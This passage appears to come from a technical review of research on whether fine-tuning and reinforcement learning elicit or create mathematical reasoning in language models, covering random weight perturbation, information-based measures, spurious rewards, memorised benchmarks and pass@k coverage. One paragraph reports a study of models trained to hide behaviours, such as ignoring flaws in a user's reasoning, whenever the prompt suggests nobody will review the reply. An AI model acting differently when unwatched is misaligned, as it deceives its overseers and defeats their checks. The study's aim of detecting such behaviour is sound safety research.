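This pattern suggests that larger models already contain more of the ability, but it could instead arise because they learn more from any given example. A small model may also know the mathematics in R1's solutions but be unable to reason at such length without making a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained little or nothing from 29 worked solutions, yet its average rose by almost 10 points when reinforcement learning adjusted 13 numbers. Anyone who had tried only the worked solutions might have concluded that the ability was missing.

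### Random changes to the weights

In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did without gradual training altogether. Their method, RandOpt, works like this:

1. Make 5,000 copies of a model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Test each copy on 200 training problems.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the best scores.
4. Have all 50 answer each new problem, and take the most common answer.

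The random numbers contain no mathematics, so only the selection provides information about the task. Identifying one copy out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and identifying 50 of them takes about 400.

On MATH-500, RandOpt raised the base model Olmo-3-7B from 31.3% to 59.3%. A majority vote among replies from the unchanged model gave 36.2%, so voting alone explains only a small part of the gain. Reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation gave 52.0%, but Gan and Isola acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning, because the trained model answered only once. These scores are low for this model, perhaps because replies were limited to 1,024 tokens. With a much longer limit, the model had scored 77.9% when given the two-token cue "Okay".

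Gan and Isola define the density of useful changes as

δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

where θ is the original weights, ε is the random change, s is the benchmark score and m is the required improvement. In words, it is the chance that a random change raises the score by at least m. This density grew steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 instruction-trained models, including when they required an improvement of 5 points. With m set to zero, the share of changes that at least matched the original model on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. That last figure partly reflects robustness, since a change that does no harm also counts. Gan and Isola call the surroundings of a large model's weights a "thicket" of solutions.

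A change that helped with one task often hurt performance on others, so the original model did not just have a general ability that any change would bring out. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next point of a curve. After pretraining on waves, lines and other shapes, some random changes made the network continue a straight line well, but none did without pretraining. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, which left no room for improvement. Varied pretraining therefore seems to matter, but Gan and Isola don't claim to know exactly why it produces thickets in language models.

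Much of what RandOpt selects for is formatting. Gan and Isola broke down its gains on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right answer but had not put it where the grading program looked. On another 12.3%, it had given a wrong answer and the selected copies gave the right one. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the gain. The changed weights don't explain all of the 12.3%, because 50 copies voted on each answer while the original model replied only once.

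RandOpt's gains levelled off as the number of copies grew, and it failed on GPT-2, a much older model with about 0.1 billion parameters. Gan and Isola leave open whether random changes can take a model far beyond what it could already do.

### Counting bits directly

The number of examples and the number of parameters are both indirect measures of information. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure information in bits. They use a standard result from information theory, that encoding an answer takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4.

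The calculation goes through the training examples in order. It records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it, and adds up these costs. It then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = [ℓ₀(y₁) + ℓ₁(y₂) + … + ℓₙ₋₁(yₙ)] − n · L

where ℓᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) is the cost of the i-th answer after training on the ones before it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average cost on test problems. EDL estimates how much the model learned from the training answers that also helps it predict new ones.

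Suppose two models initially give each correct answer a probability of 1/16, a loss of 4 bits per answer. After training on 100 examples, both give each correct answer a probability of 93%, a loss of about 0.1 bits.

The first model can already multiply and needs only one example to learn that a new symbol in the questions means multiplication. The first answer takes 4 bits to encode and the other 99 take 0.1 bits each, for a total of 13.9 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits gives an EDL of 3.9 bits.

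The second model can't multiply, and the number of bits needed to encode each answer falls in equal steps from 4 to 0.1 over the 100 examples. The average is 2.05 bits, so the total is 205 bits and the EDL is 195 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the one that had to learn to multiply absorbed 50 times as much information.

They also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. For the model that could already multiply, it falls from 3.9 bits with one example to 0.039 bits with 100. For the other, it rises from about 0.2 bits with ten examples to almost 2 bits with 100. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall steadily when training elicits an ability, and to rise at least temporarily when training teaches one.

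Memorising the training answers does not raise EDL in the long run, because it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to encode new answers. If a researcher shuffles the answers so that there is nothing to learn, EDL should be about zero. But learning a format does raise EDL, because new answers share it. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, so comparisons require the same algorithm. The theory covers only training on demonstrations, so nobody can yet use it to calculate how many bits DeepSeek-R1-Zero absorbed in reinforcement learning.

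### Tests where the starting point is known

*Bits That Count*, a companion paper presented at ICML 2026, applied EDL to real models. It found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large share of its best score. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. In their summary of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion.

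In the most useful experiment, the researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information the models needed to learn a related task. Learning the skill first reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100. It also changed the pattern of EDL from the one expected when training teaches a new ability to the one expected when training elicits an existing ability. In a separate check, shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

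This shows that a model with a skill needs little training to learn a related task. It is less secure to infer that a model already had a skill because it needed little training to learn a task. The rule to be learned might be very simple, or most of the improvement might come from learning the format.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also tested behaviours other than mathematics in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They gave each of five versions of Qwen3-8B a different hidden behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning. The models showed the behaviour only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. They then trained these models and matching controls on 450 open examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than its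 control.

The difference disappeared when they updated too few parameters, because neither model learned anything, and when they updated too many, because both models learned the behaviour fully. A single model's response to a small update is therefore hard to interpret without a control. There was also a false negative when they trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. The model with hidden laziness struggled to learn even laziness with 5% of its parameters updated. Because all the models could already perform these behaviours, the experiment mainly shows that small updates can detect a difference in readiness, and is less informative about whether they can detect a missing skill.

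### What the starting model had already learned

Even a sound inference that an ability was already present applies only to the model the experiment started with. LIMO, s1 and the experiment with 29 solutions all started with instruction-trained models, so we can't tell from them how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from the model developers' post-training.

Starting from a base model only partly solves this problem. Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data included reasoning traces, which may have taught it the reasoning that RandOpt's random changes then brought out.

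Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. They suggest that the architecture or the pretraining may explain this difference. They also mention that Qwen, whose training data is private, may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case some of the gain from a tiny update could come from remembered solutions.

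## Memorised problems and rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 rose almost as much as it did with rewards for correct answers.

### Five ways to reward a reply

Every run used GRPO, the group-based algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The runs differed only in the rule for giving a reply 1 point rather than 0. The base model scored 49.4% before training.

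| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only training problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded replies that gave that answer. They suggest this can still help because many wrong answers come from largely sound reasoning, and because a reply needs an extractable answer to receive the reward.

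That explanation doesn't work for the random reward, which contains no information about the reply. Yet this reward raised the score by roughly 15 to 20 points, whether a reply's chance of being rewarded was 70% or 0.1%.

The same rewards mostly failed on other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards, although correct rewards clearly helped OLMo2-7B. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the random, wrong-answer and format rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other three changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the largest of those gains amounts to little more than one problem.

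### How a coin toss can change a model

GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average for its group. If rewards are set by coin toss, a correct reply is as likely to score below the average as above it. When the model is strong, most replies may be correct, whether or not they are rewarded. Over many tosses, the updates that raise any token's probability and those that lower it should therefore cancel out.

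Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one batch of replies can move the model. The program makes several small updates from the same batch. At each one, it computes the ratio R of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the reply. In their runs, a token in an above-average reply gets no further upward push once R exceeds 1.2, and a token in a below-average reply gets no further downward push once R falls below 0.8. With random rewards, the average push on a token is then:

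- upward when R is below 0.8, because only the upward pushes remain
- zero when R is between 0.8 and 1.2, because the pushes cancel
- downward when R is above 1.2, because only the downward pushes remain

This downward push applies to a token that starts with a probability of 0.02 as soon as its probability passes 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. Shao and colleagues argue that this gradually concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write.

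When they removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average, though a few runs still reached high scores by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, choosing between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

Clipping may not be the whole explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. It proposes instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong replies for them to reinforce. This would explain limited harm more easily than a 21-point gain.

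### Reasoning in Python

If random rewards strengthen existing habits, they should help only when those habits are good. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's replies to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Replies with code were correct 60.9% of the time. Shao and colleagues give several accuracy figures for replies without code, but 28% is the only one consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.

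Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of replies with code to 95.6%. If replies with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, that change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the actual gain. This estimate is rough, because the model may have used code more often on problems suited to code.

The researchers also changed the habit directly by making every reply begin "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its replies but was more accurate without it, and almost all of its gain from training came on problems where it stopped using code.

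So code caused some of the improvement, but it can't be the only cause. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when replies also had to avoid Python, as expected if the gains came from code. But the wrong-answer reward worked just as well on MATH-500 under the same restriction. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped, which suggests that training could strengthen several of the model's existing habits.

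### Completing problems from memory

Training might also have strengthened a tendency to repeat remembered solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a benchmark problem and let them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

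The table shows how often models given the first 60% of a problem reproduced the rest exactly. The last two benchmarks are newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B (base) | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, an easier contest than AIME | 42.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
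| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model can sometimes guess how a problem ends. Llama, for example, completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw 80% of the text. But guessing can't plausibly explain a completion rate above 50% when a model sees only 60% of the text, especially when the rate falls to zero on newer problems.

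Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered some problems correctly when given only part of their text. It got four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right when given the full text, and four when given only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it got five right with the full text and none with the first 40%. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised some of the older problems and their answers. Memorisation may also have contributed to scores in other experiments, such as the token-cue results for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

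Remembering a problem doesn't mean that a model is unable to solve it, so Wu and colleagues also trained models on problems that nobody had published. A program generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often had long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

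where a is the model's answer, b is the right one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best reward the base model had reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer expressions. Rewarding answers for being wrong quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the random-reward gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memory. They accept the clipping mechanism but think it strengthened remembered answers, which already had high probabilities. The arithmetic experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than the completion test does, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. For example, a habit of setting up a problem in code could help with a geometry question and not help with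 an expression that is already written out.

The contrast between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is harder to explain without memory, since a useful habit should have helped with both contests.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the network that seem to switch on memorised answers during this kind of training. But it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also include any question the model had learned to solve by reasoning, so the argument is partly circular.

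### Low starting scores

A simpler objection is that the base model's measured score of 49.4% was too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the experiment that trained on a single problem. Most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations. Some models scored lower after training than their base models did in a better test. The causes included unsuitable prompts and sampling settings, and programs that failed to extract answers.

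In Shao and colleagues' own tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 49.4% with its default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another project and 68.8% when a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin came before the question. Better formatting can't explain most of the gain from 49.4% to 68.8%, because the share of replies with an extractable answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%.

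Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from the same model by using greedy decoding and removing the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. With the template, it scored 50.6%. Training with random rewards had brought the model to about 71%, no higher than this change of format did. Training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, a gain of about 6 points over 72.2%, rather than 29 over the original starting score.

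These comparisons are rough because the evaluations differed. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, which might also have done better with another prompt. However, when Shao and colleagues trained the model under three ordinary prompts, its final scores were similar. The better prompts therefore seem to have raised the starting score much more than the final one.

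### Random rewards on OLMo

Memorisation and low starting scores explain much of Qwen's results on MATH-500, but random rewards can also work without memorised test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Even correct rewards barely helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. For later pretraining checkpoints, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once mid-training had begun, random rewards produced large gains in some runs.

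To find out whether this depended on the replies or on the model, they took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and had each write a set of replies. They then assigned random rewards to the replies and trained both checkpoints on each set. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination of reply set and trained checkpoint.

| Source of replies | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
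|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from exactly the same replies and rewards, so something about the model itself also mattered. The quality of the replies can't fully explain the gains, although *Exploration vs Exploitation* would suggest that it does.

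The best scores exaggerate the effect, though. The run that reached 80% accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average gain in its row, so the other 15 runs gained almost nothing between them. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, even if the rewards don't use it, much as RandOpt found useful changes by testing thousands of random ones. The last row is better evidence because its average gain is too large to come from one run.

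In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so training must have made existing skills easier to use, perhaps by strengthening the habit of working step by step or giving the answer in the right form. The team saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which counts against the idea that only Qwen responds to random rewards.

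### What applies beyond Qwen

A reward that ignores correctness gives a model no information about which techniques work. If a score rises reliably under such a reward, the model must already have had most of what it needed, but that could be a reasoning habit, a remembered answer or the ability to follow a format. Random rewards are therefore a useful control, as Shao and colleagues recommend in the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. In their setup, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one correctly labelled problem raised its MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, 4.6 more than random rewards did, so most of the gain can't be credited to the problem or its label.

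The result is harder to interpret when only correct rewards help, as with OLMo2-7B. The model may be learning something new, or it may already have been able to write good solutions, but too rarely for random rewards to strengthen them. In that case, the correct rewards were needed only to pick those solutions out.

The size of the original effect seems specific to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on older benchmarks. That model had an unusually useful tendency to write code, had memorised many of the test problems and scored poorly with its default prompt. Shao and colleagues first attributed the gains to strong reasoning that training brought out, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

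## What reinforcement learning does to the set of solvable problems

A reward for correct answers contains information about which solutions work, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If it does, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when both get many attempts at each. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts.

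### The crossing curves

Most of the trained models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B and to the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It trained them on problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two models with strong scores on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Each trained model got the same prompt as its base model, without worked examples. That prompt probably held back the base models, which often wrote badly formatted or meaningless replies, so it doesn't explain why they did well.

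At k = 1, the trained models had higher pass@k scores, by nearly 30 points for the two AIME specialists. The base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

Curves cross like this when training makes some problems much easier for the model and others much harder. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 2%, and training raises this to 50% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 60%.

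The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 coding problems, another trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not. The coding result is useful because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, although the starting model in that comparison was an instruction-trained model rather than a base model.

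Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves to see how the effect develops. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, new problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
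| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the new Omni-MATH problems rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Three of the six algorithms compared finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at k = 256 on these problems. So a short run can leave coverage nearly unchanged, and the clear losses in this experiment came with longer training.

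Training also makes a model's replies less varied, so the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until the entropy of its replies matched the base model's. This recovered some of the lost coverage but not all of it. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems at large k.

### Were the base model's successes real?

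Some of the base model's successes at large k must be luck, since 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME problems, as many as the trained model did. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that the models solved at least once but less than 5% of the time.

On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model had done so for 23 out of 25. This is good evidence that rare successes on grade-school problems are mostly genuine.

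For AIME 2024, they first asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer without any working and dropped any problem it occasionally got right, since those looked easy to guess. The base model had solved seven of the remaining 18 problems with an accuracy below 5%. Leaving aside one unclear case, it had a valid solution to five out of six, while the trained model had valid solutions to four out of six. These numbers are too small to show which model reasons better on hard problems. When Wen and colleagues had an automatic judge check the reasoning, the trained model they tested stayed ahead on AIME even at k = 1,024.

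One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct also shows how difficult such checks are. The problem gives the number of residents who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the base model sets up the right equation. It then calculates 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, and it reaches the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, so it is defensible to call this solution valid. But the cancellation could be luck, or the model may have remembered the answer, since Qwen2.5-7B could reproduce parts of some AIME 2024 problems from memory.

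The researchers also tried to test directly whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which for a reply y of T tokens to a problem x is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Researchers had the base model and its trained version write 16 replies to each of two AIME 2024 problems, then measured the base model's perplexity on the replies. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's replies was low, in the same range as on the more predictable of its own replies. This would be unusual if the trained model had learned a way of reasoning foreign to the base model.

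The test used only two problems, though, and an average over tokens can hide the step that matters. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the solution 10,000 times rarer. So the test supports the claim that the two models write in a similar way, but it can't establish that the base model could in practice have produced all of the trained model's solutions.

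### Distillation from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, which is demonstration training on solutions written by a stronger model. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models built from it: its instruction-trained version, Oat-Zero, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked, while RLVR works with the patterns it already has.

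This is to be expected, because RLVR can't reward a method the model never tries. A teacher's solution can contain such a method, and training on demonstrations raises the probability of every token in that solution.

The comparison was not controlled, because the distilled model and Oat-Zero differed in the amount and kind of training data as well as in the training method. Part of the distilled model's advantage could also come from habits such as writing longer solutions and checking them, which the base model may have had in a weak form. The same question applies to the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning. Either that training added something new or the patterns were already present in DeepSeek's much larger base model.

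### Two newer measurements

In September 2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

This is a clear but easy case of sharpening. Greedy decoding gave wrong answers on these 29 problems, but a single sample from the base model was already correct 23.5% of the time, and eight samples included a correct answer 78% of the time. If training expands what a model can solve, the evidence will come from problems where the base model's success rate is close to zero, and none of the 29 had a rate that low.

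Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, through 13 checkpoints of its RLVR training. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue for sharpening, even though the rise in pass@256 looks like evidence of expansion. Their reasons are that the model could already solve nearly all the problems at the start and that its internal signals of arithmetic errors hardly changed during training.

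The rise in pass@256 is too small to support either side, since the model went from solving 121 of 128 problems to solving 124. The first checkpoint had already gone through instruction training and then 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so this is not a comparison with a base model. The result still shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always shrink coverage, perhaps because pass@1 rose so little that the model's answers stayed almost as varied.

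### Overtraining

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls, but they dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. Their argument starts with the attempts that the model makes during training, typically eight per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the natural estimate of the success rate p is 1/8. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then

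1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

which is as good as certain. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Further training on a problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore has almost no effect on pass@256 for that problem. Yet standard training keeps updating on such problems, and each update moves more probability toward the solutions that the model already prefers. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining. Most updates can hardly raise pass@256, but they can lower it on other problems by making the model's solutions less varied.

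The argument's arithmetic is correct, but it slightly overstates what happens in training. A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a success rate p far below 1/8. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 1.6% chance of producing a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 40%. When a training set has many such problems, some of those solved once still have room to improve. The formula also covers only the problem that the model is training on. Benchmarks consist of other problems, where all improvement has to carry over from training, and an update on a solved problem might help the model with an unsolved one.

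Still, their training run went much as they had predicted. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The run by Yue and colleagues had shown the same pattern on Omni-MATH between steps 150 and 450.

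If overtraining causes the fall, training less should prevent it. Yuan and colleagues tried stopping early and a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, less to those with one to three, and skips the rest. The table compares both with a full run of the same underlying algorithm, again listing pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Benchmark | Base model | 20 epochs | Stopped after 5 epochs | Boundary Gating |
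|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 76.5% / 94.4% | 74.0% / 96.6% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 36.3% / 77.4% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% / 80.9% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.7% / 53.3% | 9.1% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

With gating, the model kept most of the gain in pass@1 and lost no coverage, so the trade-off in the earlier results can be avoided. But its pass@256 only matched the base model's on the three larger benchmarks, and the gain on AIME 2025 was three problems from a single training run. These results are better evidence that RLVR can preserve coverage than that it expands what a model can solve.

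### Problems gained and lost

A model's average can fall while it learns to solve some new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. To see whether this happened, Yuan and colleagues tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench through standard training. The base model had solved 711 at least once in 256 samples and failed on the other 265.

After two epochs, the model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711. The average reflects only the net loss of 114 problems.

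Some of these changes are noise. A model that rarely solves a problem may give no correct answer in one set of 256 samples and one in the next, without any change in the model. If the success rate is unchanged, a single success among the 512 samples is equally likely to fall in either set, and five successes have about a 3% chance of all falling in the later one. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 21 had a single correct sample and three had five or more. Of the 152 lost, 32 had five or more correct samples from the base model.

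The 3% figure applies to a single problem, but the study covered 976. The chance of getting no successes in one set and at least five in the other is highest when the success rate is about 1 in 90, where it reaches 0.9%. Across all 976 problems, chance alone would produce at most about nine such cases on average. That is enough to explain all three strong gains, but far too few to explain the 32 strong losses.

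Yuan and colleagues also note that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This is only limited evidence that training made those problems solvable, because chance can produce the same pattern. If the base model solves a problem once per 256 samples on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts in the initial test. Each later checkpoint would then have a 63% chance of solving the problem, even if training changed nothing. A second set of 256 samples per problem from the base model would have shown how many of the 265 it could solve without any training.

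A falling average doesn't show that nothing new was learned, so Yue and colleagues went too far in treating it as evidence that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability. But results on individual problems provide little evidence of new learning in standard training, and the losses are much better established than the gains.

A "lost" problem may also just have become harder for the model to solve. If the success rate has dropped from 5 in 256 to 1 in 1,000, a different prompt or more samples might still produce a correct solution.

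### Why rare solutions disappear

In July 2026, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argued that the losses should be concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. It defines these as problems with a success rate below 10% and a pass@256 above 40%, which corresponds to a success rate above about 0.2%.

This happens because the model may never produce a correct solution to such problems during training. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one 92% of the time, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from such a group. Updates on easier problems still change the weights that all problems share, and they make the model's outputs less varied. If the rare solution becomes even rarer before training has reinforced it, it may never appear again. Over 20 epochs of eight attempts each, a problem whose success rate stayed at 1% would have a 20%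 chance of never producing a correct attempt. At a success rate of 0.2%, that chance would be 73%.

The paper tests a remedy that treats these problems separately. If none of eight samples from the base model gives a correct answer to a problem, the method doesn't train on the reward for that problem and instead penalises the model for drifting from the base model's probabilities. Across three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports that this raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH from 68.3% with ordinary GRPO to 73.0%, and also improved pass@1.

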